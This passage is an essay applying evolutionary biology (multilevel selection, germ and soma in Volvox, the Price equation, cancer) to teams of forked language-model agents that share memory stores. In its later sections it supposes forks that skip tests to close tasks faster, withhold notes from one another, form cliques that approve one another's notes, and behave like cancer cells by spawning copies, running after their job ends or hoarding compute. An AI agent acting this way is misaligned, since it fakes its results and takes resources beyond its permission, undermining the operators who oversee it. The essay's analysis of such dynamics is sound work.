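A store differs from a pasture or a fishery because reading a note doesn't use it up. The scarce resource is space in each agent's context. The Minecraft agents see short descriptions of the 20 skills with the strongest records, plus some that match their current goal, so a useless entry can displace a useful one. Clutter is therefore a more likely problem than depletion. A common store can also spread a harmful entry to every fork.

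The usual worry with a common resource is that some users will contribute nothing. Yuan and colleagues' design largely avoids this problem because every agent automatically reviews its day and submits its lessons. CORAL lets agents decide whether to contribute, but a fork that saved time by never writing notes would have an evolutionary advantage only if operators chose which forks to copy based on each fork's own output.

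Some stores behave like a nervous system. In the earlier experiment on unprompted coordination, the value an agent needed from its partner was useful only for the task at hand, like a signal in a nerve. But a store can be useful without coordinating anything, as it was in Minecraft, so the comparison covers only part of what stores do.

The best evidence for the genome comparison is an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues copied one group's memory store into a new group. The original group had used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for 30 game days, and the new one used a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Agents averaged 19.7 deaths each with the inherited store, compared with 25.7 with empty stores. Seven of nine agents found diamonds with the inherited store, compared with three with empty stores. Each condition had only three runs.

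This shows that a store can help agents that had no part in writing it, as a textbook can. A genome also makes offspring resemble their own parents more than other parents, and showing that a store does the same would require several parent groups with different stores. A store also changes differently from a genome, since lessons that forks learn during the week go straight into the archive, whereas most of what an animal learns never reaches its genes. This difference need not rule out evolution, because Lewontin's principles allow inheritance through culture.

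A live store is probably best described as a common resource that sometimes coordinates work. An archive could come to act like a genome, but only if the company copied different archives into different teams and the differences persisted.

### Sharing and variation

Sharing a memory tends to weaken selection among the forks in a swarm, because it removes the differences that selection acts on. If one fork finds a better way to run the tests and writes it to the memory, the others can adopt it the same day. Unlike a bottleneck, which makes members alike only once, a live memory can keep making forks alike for as long as they run.

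How a shared store affects selection among collectives depends on who can read it. Suppose agents differ in how much of their time they spend on testing, and this affects how often operators copy them. Let V_W be the variance in testing time among agents within a collective and V_B the variance among the collectives' averages. If each collective has its own store, and reading it moves each agent a fraction s of the way towards its collective's average, V_W shrinks to (1 − s)²V_W and V_B stays the same. If all the collectives use one store, and reading it moves each agent a fraction u of the way towards the average of all agents, both variances shrink to (1 − u)² times their original values.

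| Arrangement, with both variances starting at 1 | V_W | V_B | Share of variance between collectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A separate store for each collective, s = ½ | ¼ | 1 | 80% |
| One store for all collectives, u = ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 50% |

If reproductive success rises linearly with the trait, and equally steeply at both levels, the strength of selection at each level is proportional to the trait's variance at that level. Giving each collective its own memory store then cuts selection within collectives to a quarter and leaves selection among them unchanged, while a single store for everyone cuts both to a quarter. A transition should therefore be more likely when agents share memory within their collective but not with other collectives. This boundary would act like the immune reaction that keeps neighbouring sea squirt colonies apart.

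This conclusion is an inference from evolutionary theory, since none of the experiments above measured variation within or between collectives. The model is also very simple. Real agents might copy the best method they find instead of moving towards the average, which would improve their work but still make them more alike.

Engineers often have good reasons to keep memory open instead. Weng and colleagues describe the group as the basic unit of evolution in their system, but they designed it to overcome the isolation of separate lineages. All the agents go into one archive, and the system scores each one separately, multiplying its performance by the square root of its novelty. An agent's novelty is how much the set of problems it solves differs, on average, from those solved by the agents most similar to it. An agent with a performance of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.49 scores 0.35, while one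 with a performance of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.25 scores only 0.30.

The two agents with the highest scores become the next parents, whichever groups they came from. The novelty score helps preserve variety among agents, but it doesn't preserve groups. Groups in this system have no lasting membership and no memory of their own, so Weng and colleagues' results are evidence for the benefits of pooling experience but not for selection among collectives.

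There are also practical reasons to limit sharing. *MemCo* (2026) points out that the value of an experience can depend on the environment of the agent that receives it. In a test on web tasks, *Learning from Others, Acting for You* found that a search worked better when it checked the scope of each entry first than when it ranked all local and shared entries together. Companies also have secrets to protect. Boundaries between stores could therefore arise for reasons unrelated to evolution and, as a side effect, strengthen selection among collectives.

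### Can relations among agents create an individual?

Watson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Design for an Individual* that a new individual exists only when the group changes which traits selection favours in its members. Measuring variance between groups doesn't settle whether a group is an individual because, as they note, an observer could draw boundaries around any sets of organisms and calculate the variance between them.

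A group can do this only if the same trait helps alongside some members and harms alongside others, as happens when members need to divide the work. If the group's success is just the sum of what its members contribute, a trait that adds to the total does so whoever the other members are, so the members' own traits fully explain that success. Synergy that changes only how much a trait helps is not enough either.

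Suppose that two forks share a job that needs one of them to write code and the other to test it. Let z be 0 for a fork that writes and 1 for a fork that tests. The job succeeds only if the forks do different things:

success = z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂

If the first fork switches from writing to testing, success rises from 0 to 1 when the second fork is writing, but falls from 1 to 0 when the second is already testing. Neither task is better in itself, so the useful trait is a rule that relates one fork's task to the other's, such as "do whatever your partner is not doing".

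A collective that is becoming an individual needs members that behave differently so that they can divide labour, but if those differences are inherited, selection within the collective can act on them. A flexible rule that every member inherits avoids this problem, because members can take different roles without inherited differences in fitness. Animal cells, for example, carry the same genes but become muscle or nerve depending on the signals around them. A shared store could likewise make a team's behaviour more varied while reducing its inherited variation.

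It is harder to explain how such relations could evolve before there is a collective for selection to act on. Watson and colleagues answer by analogy with neural networks. A simple network can learn by strengthening the connections between units that are active together, with no feedback on how well the whole network performs. They argue that natural selection has the same effect when individuals vary in how they respond to one another. Each change benefits the individual that makes it, and together the changes reorganise the whole system.

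Their most striking example is a simulated ecosystem in which competition between species represented the rules of a Sudoku puzzle. The simulation repeatedly reset the species to random population sizes and let them settle, while selection on individuals slowly changed how the species affected one another. In many cases the ecosystem eventually settled on solutions to puzzles that people find very difficult, although no selection acted on the ecosystem as a whole.

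This counts as learning, which Watson and colleagues distinguish from memory. A network could store the pattern 11 as two separate facts, that the first value is 1 and that the second value is 1. If it instead stores the relation that the two values are the same, it will also recognise the new pattern 00. A system that stores relations can therefore respond sensibly to new situations.

The hypothesis sets demanding conditions for a transition. The relations among the parts must vary and be heritable, and some parts must act before others and influence what those others do. The system must also experience repeated disturbances and some pressure to stay simple. Finally, the relations must control how the parts reproduce. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that no single model yet combines all these conditions. The Sudoku ecosystem never became a unit that reproduced, and the hypothesis still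 needs to be demonstrated.

### Does a store hold relations or only facts?

Most entries in the stores described here are facts and methods. The many links in the Minecraft store connect ideas, such as lava and obsidian, rather than agents. The system also instructs agents to leave their own identities out of the lessons they share.

LLMA-Mem's transactive memory comes closer to what Watson and colleagues have in mind. It records each agent's specialities, its success at different kinds of task, its history of working with others, and which combinations of agents suit which tasks. The system uses this information to assign roles. However, Wu and colleagues compared private and shared versions of the whole memory, so their results don't show how much the transactive part contributed.

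A record of past partnerships also differs from a general rule. If the twenty forks' archive records that fork 7 is good at finding errors, the entry is useless on Monday, because fork 7 no longer exists. A rule that one fork should always test what another has written would still apply. Each new fork could inherit the rule and take either role, much as cells with the same genes take different roles in a body.

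Even a good rule has no effect unless the forks read and follow it. A connection in a neural network changes the signal directly, but a fork has to look in the store at the right time. The agents in the earlier experiment often looked too soon. The link to reproduction is also missing. LLMA-Mem's agents take on roles but produce no offspring. Weng and colleagues' agents do produce modified copies, but each agent is selected as a parent on its own score, regardless of how well it worked with its partner.

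## When does division of labour among agents become a split between germ and soma?

A honeybee colony divides both tasks and reproduction. Young workers mostly tend the brood while older ones collect food, and the queen lays nearly all the eggs. Biologists use "germ" for the parts that give rise to the next generation and "soma" for the parts that work but leave no descendants beyond the body. The young and older workers are both soma, even though they do different jobs.

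Many agent systems divide tasks. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator plans a job and hands parts of it to agents that browse the web, read files or write code. Being the most important agent in the team wouldn't make the orchestrator germ, since an animal's brain directs the rest of the body and is still soma. Whether such a team also divides reproduction depends on what the next team inherits and from which agents.

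### From Chlamydomonas to Volvox

The volvocine algae are freshwater green algae that range from single cells to bodies with thousands of cells. *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* (Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod, 2023) dates their first multicellular forms to about 240 million years ago, much later than the first animals. No known living animals resemble the intermediate stages in animal evolution, but many of these algae still have simple bodies. Although the species are not one another's ancestors, together they suggest how a body could have evolved.

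| Alga | Number of cells | Germ and soma? |
|---|---|---|
| *Chlamydomonas* | 1 | No: one cell does everything |
| *Gonium* | 8 to 16, in a flat plate | No |
| *Eudorina* and similar genera | 16 to 64, in a ball | Not under normal conditions |
| *Pleodorina* | 32 to 128 | Partly: some cells are soma |
| *Volvox carteri* | About 1,000 to 2,000 | Yes: up to 16 germ cells, and the rest are soma |

A *Chlamydomonas* cell swims with two whip-like flagella, but volvocine cells cannot swim properly while they divide. Every cell in a *Gonium* colony faces this conflict between moving and reproducing. *Volvox carteri* avoids it by using different cells for each task. Its small somatic cells keep swimming, while its germ cells have no flagella and grow to as much as 1,000 times the volume of a somatic cell before they divide into young. *Cell-Type Transcriptomes of the Multicellular Green Alga Volvox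 carteri* reports that the mother's somatic cells age and die after the young hatch.

In *Volvox carteri*, a gene called *regA* keeps the somatic cells from reproducing. It switches on in the small cells of the young organism, and its protein probably shuts down genes that a cell needs to develop as germ. In mutants with a defective *regA*, the somatic cells seem to develop normally at first, but then lose their specialised form and start to reproduce. So a normal somatic cell still has the genes for reproduction.

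The gene *regA* probably evolved from an older one. A single-celled alga does better if it stops reproducing when conditions are bad and resumes when they improve. Grochau-Wright and colleagues argue that the older gene had this role, and that a temporary response to stress became permanent in some cells. Soma also seems to have evolved repeatedly in these algae. Grochau-Wright and colleagues estimate four to six separate origins, and *Volvox and volvocine green algae* gives at least three. In *Astrephomene*, one of these cases, only two or four cells in a colony of 32 or 64 are soma, according to *Genome sequencing of the multicellular alga Astrephomene provides insights into convergent evolution*.

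### When specialising pays

All the cells in a *Gonium* colony descend from one cell, yet the colony has no soma, so close kinship is not enough to produce it. *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Michod, 2006) uses a simple model to find out what else is needed. Each cell contributes an amount v to the group's survival, for example by swimming, and an amount b to its reproduction. The group's viability V is the average of v over its cells, and its fecundity B is the average of b. Michod defines the group's fitness as W = VB, because a group that cannot survive or cannot reproduce leaves no descendants.

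The result follows from the definition of covariance, which is positive if cells that are good at one activity tend to be good at the other, and negative if they tend to be bad at it:

Cov(v, b) = mean(vb) − VB

Rearranging this gives the group's fitness:

W = VB = mean(vb) − Cov(v, b)

The term mean(vb) is the average fitness the cells would have if each depended only on its own v and b. A negative covariance therefore makes the group fitter than that average, even when the group has only two cells.

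| The two cells, as (v, b) | V | B | Mean of vb | Covariance | Group fitness W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists: (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Specialists: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Better generalists: (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

Each specialist alone has a fitness of zero, because one never reproduces and the other cannot survive. Together they have a fitness of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the weaker generalists. Biologists use the term *fitness decoupling* when a group's reproductive success can rise while that of its parts, taken alone, falls.

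Specialising doesn't always benefit the group. The specialists have the same negative covariance whichever generalists they compete with, but they lose to the pair of generalists that scores 0.49. The group gains from specialists if, and only if, a cell that divides its effort equally achieves less than half of its best performance at each activity. Michod describes such a trade-off as convex.

Michod also simulated 10,000 cells in groups of six with a convex trade-off. After 100 generations, the cells had specialised completely in survival or reproduction. Cells that lived alone never specialised, and their highest possible fitness was about half that of groups. Michod thinks that reproduction becomes a greater burden as colonies grow, which makes the trade-off more convex and could explain why only the larger algae have soma.

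Michod assumes no selection among the cells of a group, which fits forks that cannot leave offspring of their own. But forks differ from cells in being able to share the work of reproduction. *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* points out that cells can help one another survive but cannot share reproduction, since two cells cannot each do half the growth that a division requires. Twenty forks can each write a twentieth of an archive, so agents have less reason than cells to leave reproduction to a few members.

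### Experiments with digital organisms

In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) tested how division of labour evolves in groups of digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. They penalised groups when their members switched between tasks. As the penalty rose, more groups evolved a division of labour. Some organisms coordinated their roles by sending messages, and others used their positions in the group. When the penalty was high, many organisms could no longer perform their tasks alone.

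A member can lose this independence by relying on other members' results. The BEACON Center, a research centre that reported on the work, describes groups in which some organisms solved simple logic problems and sent the answers to another organism, which combined them to solve a harder problem.

*The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (Goldsby, 2011) uses mutual information, which Krakauer and colleagues apply to individuality, to measure how far a group has divided its tasks. The score is high if knowing which organism acted helps predict the task. It is low if every organism does every task or if they all do the same one. The score does not depend on which organisms leave descendants, so a group can have a perfect score without any soma.

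Goldsby also describes a setup in which the software keeps a separate germ line for each group. When a group succeeds, its germ line supplies the single organism that starts a new group. The working organisms can specialise in any task without affecting which organism founds the next group, because the experimenters have already arranged for the founder to come from the germ line.

In a later experiment, the cells' own programs could determine which cells were able to found a new body. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, created worlds of 400 digital bodies, each with up to 25 cells. Every body grew from one cell and gained resources when its cells computed logic functions. Once a body had collected 500 units of resources, the software randomly chose one of its eligible cells to found a new body, which replaced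 an existing one. A cell could run an instruction that made it and its daughter cells ineligible.

Each time a cell did useful work by computing any function except the simplest, every instruction in its program had a small chance of mutating. The design imitates living cells, which can damage their DNA when they produce energy. According to the "dirty work" hypothesis, bodies evolved soma so that some cells could do the damaging work while others kept the genes intact.

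Goldsby and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times at each level of damage. Without damage, few cells became ineligible. When each instruction had a 0.075% chance of mutating, about 72% of cells became ineligible, and they did 99% of the damaging work. Each averaged 64 damaging computations, compared with 0.6 for an eligible cell. At the highest levels of damage, ineligible cells became less common again, because a cell that did the work was likely to ruin its own program.

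Some cells first took on most of the damaging work while they could still found new bodies, and only later evolved to block their own reproduction. To test whether this unequal division of work mattered, Goldsby and colleagues spread the damage evenly across all cells that could found new bodies, so that none could avoid it by leaving the work to others. The share of cells that could not found new bodies then fell to about 6%. Unequal work therefore seems to have been an important step towards soma, at least in this system.

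Goldsby and colleagues also removed the blocking instruction from some cells in populations that had evolved soma. These cells spread at first because they could found new bodies, but eventually died out because they passed more damage to their descendants.

Working doesn't damage a fork's model weights, but it fills the fork's working record with failed attempts, wrong guesses and text from unreliable sources. If the company started next week's team by forking one of this week's busiest workers, all twenty new forks would inherit that clutter. A team might do better if its founder stayed out of the daily work, like a quiet germ cell. But an operator could instead save a clean copy of the agent on Monday morning, which would have neither the clutter nor the week's lessons. A separate founder would be more useful than the saved copy only if it could learn from the other agents without taking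 on their clutter.

### Roles among language-model agents

Agents can develop separate roles even when nobody assigns them. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained seven agents to play a game in which apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean. The agents used the same language model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. All seven received the same reward, based on how many apples the team ate. Three agents became eaters, three cleaned the river and ate nothing, and one hardly moved. The full method produced about 93 apples per game, while a team with one shared adapter averaged 0.1.

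A cleaner that eats no apples resembles a sterile worker, but its adapter continued into the next round just as an eater's did, because the training procedure updated and saved every agent's adapter. The team therefore had seven lines of descent and no soma. Mao and Perrault checked the roles in only one training run, so another run might divide the work differently.

Their cooking games show how easily an observer could mistake a restricted environment for lost independence. In one kitchen, neither side had everything needed to make soup, so any agent would have failed alone. Two agents delivered 7.6 soups per game there together and none when either worked alone. In another kitchen, where both agents could reach everything, one did most of the work while the other mostly waited, yet each could still deliver soup by itself. A fair test of whether an agent depends on its team must therefore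 give that agent the tools and access needed to succeed alone.

Roles that come only from written instructions are easier to remove. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) used one model as a planner, an executor and a reviewer, then replaced the three sets of role instructions with one general prompt. On a mathematics test, all three agents gave their own final answers in at most 12% of first rounds with roles and at least 85% without them. Part of the increase is because the general prompt asked each agent for an answer. Losing specialisation did not make the team's first answers less accurate.

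The reviewer's role mattered more because it controlled when the team could submit an answer. An outside evaluator that knew the solution checked each submission and gave a hint if it was wrong. With the gemma-4 model, the team with roles eventually corrected 22% of its wrong first answers, compared with 61% for the team without them. In a further test, Yang and colleagues kept the role instructions but submitted an answer every round, whether or not the reviewer approved, and the share of corrected answers rose from 20% to 61%. This was a single exploratory run on 400 problems, but it suggests that control over a team's submissions can matter more than how the team divides its tasks.

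Other studies disagree about how much roles help. In *AgentGroupChat-V2* (2025), average accuracy rose from 32.5% with two specialised agents to 53.5% with five, but fell from 34.5% to 31.5% when all agents had the same general role. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports no gain from professional labels alone, and finds that giving a role a special capability helps only when that capability constrains how the agents work. The benefit of specialising probably depends on the job and on how the system enforces the roles.

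Michod's model suggests when a pair of forks might do better if one specialised in keeping the archive. Suppose that two forks each divide their time equally between programming and editing, and lose a fifth of it to switching. Each achieves 0.4 at both activities, so the pair totals 0.8 at each, while two specialists would total 1. If editing the archive also helped a fork program, each might achieve 0.7 at both, for a total of 1.4, and specialising would make the pair worse off. This comparison works only if the next team depends on the archive. If the operator could start an equally good team from an old saved copy, a team that wrote nothing would still have a successor.

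### Who writes what the next team inherits?

In the twenty-fork example, the operator supplies the next team's instructions and tools, so the forks influence that team only through the archive. All twenty forks write to the archive, so their team has no germ line, even if one fork plans the work and the other nineteen carry it out.

If only one fork, a curator, could write to the shared memory that the next team inherits, write access would work somewhat like a germ line. The other forks could read the memory and report to the curator, but their discoveries would reach the next team only if the curator recorded them. Any changes they made to their own records would end with them. This is an inference from biology, and no study described here has tested it.

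| Arrangement | What the next team inherits | Germ and soma? |
|---|---|---|
| A planner directs workers, and the operator restarts them all from saved settings | Settings that none of the agents wrote | No |
| All twenty forks write to the archive | Notes from every fork | No |
| Mao and Perrault's cleaners and eaters | Every agent's trained adapter | No: each agent has its own line of descent |
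| Only the curator writes to the archive | The curator's version of the team's notes | Partly |
| Only the curator writes to the archive, and the next team consists of forks of the curator | The curator's notes and working record | Closest to a germ line |

Unlike an animal's germ cells, a curator would pass on much of what the workers had learned, so the workers could still influence the next team through their reports. The writer also does not have to be an agent. In the Minecraft system, an aggregator that was not an agent merged the lessons.

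It also matters whether a worker could still found a team. Suppose the curator fails. If any worker could take over by reading the store, and the next team would be just as good, the curator's job is important but the workers have lost little of their ability to found a team. If each worker had kept only a narrow record of its own part, a team founded by one of them might start much worse off, and the workers would be closer to soma. An agent that gives up its own run to help the others is not soma if the operator later restarts it with its memory intact.

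### Can a prompt undo the split?

One objection is that the forks only have jobs, since the operator can turn a worker into a curator at any time with one new instruction. The forks share the same weights, so nothing in the model itself confines a fork to its role. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports that roles can become stable without central control, but agents that keep to their roles may still be able to change them.

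Many living individuals don't have a fixed division between germ and soma either. A willow twig can take root and grow into a whole tree, and plants produce flowers from shoots that earlier produced leaves. Some colonial animals make eggs and sperm throughout life from stem cells that also build other tissues. In siphonophores, the zooids that carry the gonads bud from the same growth zones as other zooids. Michod notes that even one species of *Volvox*, *V. aureus*, forms its reproductive cells late in development, sometimes from somatic cells. An early and permanent germ line therefore cannot be necessary for being an individual.

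This answers only part of the objection, because a willow's inherited development controls which of its cells form flowers, whereas an operator assigns the forks' roles from outside. The forks would be more like a willow if the archive contained a rule for choosing a curator, the software enforced it, and each new team inherited the same arrangement. Workers could then become curators as a normal part of the team's life, much as somatic cells in *Volvox aureus* can become reproductive.

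The software would have to enforce the rule because instructions alone are a weak barrier. Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter design, in which the planner had to use a message format with no space for a final answer. The planner never gave one, although it sometimes still did much of the calculation. Under this restriction, between 8% and 17% of runs never finished. A write permission would work similarly. A worker without it might be capable of editing the archive, but the software would block the edit, much as *regA* stops a somatic cell from reproducing.

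The comparison with *regA* fails if the operator can copy a worker. The copy would inherit the worker's whole record without using the store, so the restriction on writing would not have stopped the worker from reproducing. A curator's write access could separate germ from soma only if the operator started new teams from the archive or the curator, and not from any worker that was doing well.

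## What keeps forked agents from competing with one another?

If an operator starts new teams from whichever agents are doing well, the agents have something to compete for. Suppose the operator builds each new team by forking the agents that closed the most tasks the week before. An agent that spends an hour writing a careful note for the shared store closes fewer tasks that day, while its teammates close more because they can read the note. Agents whose records lead them to write notes would leave fewer copies than agents that only read. After some weeks, the team might have hardly any note-writers left, and it would get less done than the original team did.

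Bacteria that live in groups also compete with one another. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) describes how some cells of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* release molecules that capture iron, and any nearby cell can absorb that iron. Making the molecules slows a cell's growth, so cells that only take up the iron multiply faster than the producers beside them. A group can become an individual only if something weakens or outweighs this kind of competition.

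### Selection at two levels

Biologists compare the two levels of selection with an equation that George Price published in 1970 and extended to groups in 1972. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) traces essentially all modern work on group selection to that extension and to W. D. Hamilton's development of it.

Let z be an agent's trait and w its fitness, here the average number of copies it leaves in the next round. Z and W are the averages of z and w in one collective. If the collectives start out the same size and every copy has the same trait as its parent, then

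w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + average of Cov(w, z) within each collective

Here w̄ is the average fitness of all the agents, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one round to the next. The first term on the right is positive if collectives with more of the trait reproduce more. The second is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies than other members of their own collective.

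Suppose two collectives have ten agents each, and z is 1 for an agent that helps the others and 0 for a free-rider. Eight agents help in collective A and two in collective B. An agent's fitness is 1 plus twice its collective's share of helpers, minus 0.5 if it helps.

| | Collective A | Collective B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of helpers | 80% | 20% |
| Fitness of each helper | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Fitness of each free-rider | 2.6 | 1.4 |
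| Average fitness | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Share of helpers in the next round | 76.4% | 13.8% |

The two shares of helpers lie 0.3 above and below their average of 0.5, and the two average fitnesses lie 0.45 above and below their average of 1.75. The covariance between collectives is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. Within each collective, the variance in helping is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Helping lowers an agent's fitness by 0.5, so the covariance within each collective is −0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08. Adding the two covariances gives 0.055, and dividing by the average fitness of 1.75 gives a rise of 0.031, so helpers go from 50% to about 53% of all agents.

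Helpers become rarer in both collectives and yet more common overall, because the collective with more helpers grows faster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The outcome depends on how the agents are grouped:

| The same ten helpers and ten free-riders | Between collectives | Within collectives | Sum | Helpers in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five helpers in each collective | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 43% |
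| Eight helpers in one, two in the other | 0.135 | −0.08 | 0.055 | 53% |
| All helpers in one, all free-riders in the other | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 71% |

*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains this pattern with a quantity r, the fraction of the total variation that lies between groups. Selection between groups is weighted by r, and selection within groups by 1 − r. With the fitness rule used here, helpers spread when 2r exceeds 0.5, so r must exceed 0.25. In the three rows of the table, r is 0, 0.36 and 1. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for kin, under which helping spreads when the benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the cost.

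A rise in the share of helpers in one round may not last. If the two collectives keep growing under the same rule and never break up, helpers reach about 58% of all agents after three rounds and then decline. They are below half by the sixth round because free-riders gain on them throughout inside the larger collective. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* concludes more generally that cooperation lasts only if something keeps restoring the differences between groups.

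The equation also leaves out a third term, for changes in the trait between parent and offspring, which *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) includes. For software this term could be large, since a copy of a helper might read a note in the store and stop helping. In the example, the benefit of help rises in a straight line, but real benefits often don't. Yeast cells that make a sugar-releasing enzyme lose most of the sugar to their neighbours, but free-riders gain less when many of their neighbours free-ride too, so the producers survive.

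A positive first term also doesn't prove that selection acts on collectives. *Beyond formal equivalence* warns that differences between groups can come from selection on individuals. Suppose that skilled agents have a fitness of 1.5 and unskilled agents a fitness of 1, whichever collective they belong to. If 80% of the agents in one collective are skilled and 20% in the other, the first term is still 0.045. Some critics call the equation a tautology for reasons like these. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, but thinks that separating selection from everything else is useful in itself.

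In the example, the within-collective term measures how much internal competition works against the collective. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) shows that selection reliably improves groups only if this term is close to zero. Otherwise, selection may favour traits that make the group less successful. Gardner therefore expects groups to look designed for their own success only where clonality or the repression of competition has almost ended selection within them.

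### How living things limit competition

A single-cell bottleneck sorts cells much as the last row of the table sorts agents. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, describe how a selfish mutant can spread inside a body by exploiting the cooperative cells around it. But if the next body grows from one of the mutant cells, every cell in it is selfish, so there are no cooperative cells to exploit and the body does badly against others. Mutations still occur, but the bottleneck moves the resulting differences from within bodies to between them, where selection can remove the mutant.

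The earlier a germ line separates, the less time there is for mutations to enter it. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* sets its germ cells aside after four cell divisions. Animals that form germ cells throughout life are more exposed to such mutations. For example, when colonies of some sea squirts fuse, certain cell lineages produce only germ cells and contribute nothing to the shared body.

Howe and colleagues tested whether a strict single-cell bottleneck and an early germ line are associated with greater complexity in 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Lineages with an early germ line had more cell types for their size, mostly because of a strong pattern among animals. A strict bottleneck was not related to the number of cells or cell types. Bottlenecks may still matter, because the study counted species that sometimes bud or fragment as having no strict bottleneck, even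 if they often reproduce from single cells. The benefit of an early germ line might come from more flexible development rather than reduced conflict.

Honeybees use a more active method. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. For *Worker policing in the honeybee*, Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) moved eggs from other hives into the cells of a test colony. Some eggs came from queens and others from workers in hives without a queen. Teaching slides from the University of Sussex show that an hour later, many of the workers' eggs were gone and the queens' eggs remained.

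Policing doesn't stop all worker bees from trying to reproduce. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used genetic markers to identify eggs and estimated that workers laid about 7% of the male eggs in hives with a queen. Only around one worker in 10,000 laid them, and other bees removed the eggs so quickly that very few workers' sons grew up. A colony can therefore function as a unit while some members still try to reproduce.

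Biologists first explained policing by kinship. If a queen mates with many males, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so the worker gains by removing other workers' eggs. If the queen mates only once, workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that kinship alone did not explain who produced the males. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those, workers produced less than a tenth of the males.

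Hammond and Keller think harm to the colony is an important part of the answer, since workers that lay eggs and fight over rank have less time to find food and feed the young. But this explanation is still incomplete, because *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports a species in which workers police eggs only once the colony is large, even though their relatedness stays the same and egg-laying by workers would harm a young colony more. This suggests that close kinship among forks is a poor guide to how much policing a group of them needs or has.

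Sex creates competition among genes inside an organism. In meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, the two copies of a gene normally have an equal chance of being passed on. Some genes bias meiosis to get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, even if they harm the organism. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* lists the conflict caused by such genes among those that single-celled ancestors had already resolved before multicellular bodies evolved. Where meiosis is fair, a gene can gain only by helping the whole organism reproduce.

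In programmed cell death, a damaged or unneeded cell breaks itself down in an orderly way, which ends its line of descent before it harms the body.

### Cancer as a failure of control

Cancer shows what happens when these controls fail. *Cancer across the tree of life* describes it as a breakdown of cooperation in which some cells gain at the organism's expense. Salzet (2026), in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*, treats tumour-suppressor genes, tissue structure and the immune system as means of enforcement, and cancer as the result of their collapse. In Price's terms, rapid cell division covaries positively with fitness among cells within a body but negatively with fitness among bodies.

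*Principles of cooperation across systems* lists five kinds of cooperation that cancer cells break. The cells keep dividing, fail to die when they should, abandon their normal tasks, take too many resources and spoil their surroundings. A fork could in principle do something similar in each case by starting extra copies of itself, running after its job has ended, neglecting its assigned work, using too much computing time or filling the store with useless notes. The forks in the twenty-fork example can do only some of these things, because they don't have permission to start copies.

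Just as most cancers die with the body, a fork that wastes its team's resources for a week does no lasting harm if the operator then deletes it and nothing it wrote enters the archive. It does more damage if the next team picks up the habit from its notes.

Cancer cells may also cooperate with one another. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that selection among clusters of cancer cells could favour clusters whose members share growth factors or divide reproduction among themselves. This is still a hypothesis, but it shows why cooperation among some members of a group need not benefit the whole group. If five of twenty forks checked and approved one another's notes and rejected everyone else's, they would be cooperating at the expense of the other fifteen.

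### What forks compete for

Forks can compete for computing time, space in one another's contexts, reward, and selection as the next parent. Only the last is direct competition to reproduce, but the other three affect evolution if they change which forks the operator copies or which notes reach the next team. For example, a fork that occupies the test server all morning may close more tasks than its teammates, and an operator who looks only at closed tasks would copy it.

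Competition over retrieval is a little different because the notes compete, rather than the agents. If the company archived only the most popular notes, the notes would vary, persist and leave different numbers of successors. A popular but mistaken note could then spread without helping its carrier, much as a gene that biases its own inheritance can.

Forks run on the same weights and are as alike as clones, so it might seem that they have no reason to compete. *Multicellularity in animals* explains why this is true of cells. When every cell carries the same genes, a gene that makes one cell sacrifice itself spreads if the group gains more than the cell loses. According to *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, the first multicellular groups had no internal conflict because they were small clones with almost no new mutations.

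The argument holds for the weights. They are the same in every fork, so selection among the forks cannot change them. But forks also pass on their working records, and these can differ by the end of the first day. If one fork has learned to close tasks quickly by skipping the tests, an operator who forks it copies that habit too. So r in the earlier equation depends on the trait. It might be close to 1 for a habit that every member of a team has picked up from the team's own store, and close to 0 for one that varies from fork to fork.

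Different rewards can set identical agents against each other even without inheritance. Two copies of one chess program will each try to win, because the rules give them opposite goals. Likewise, twenty forks that are each told to finish first may withhold useful notes from one another before the operator has copied any of them. This competition in behaviour becomes lower-level selection only if it affects which forks get copied and the copies inherit what caused it.

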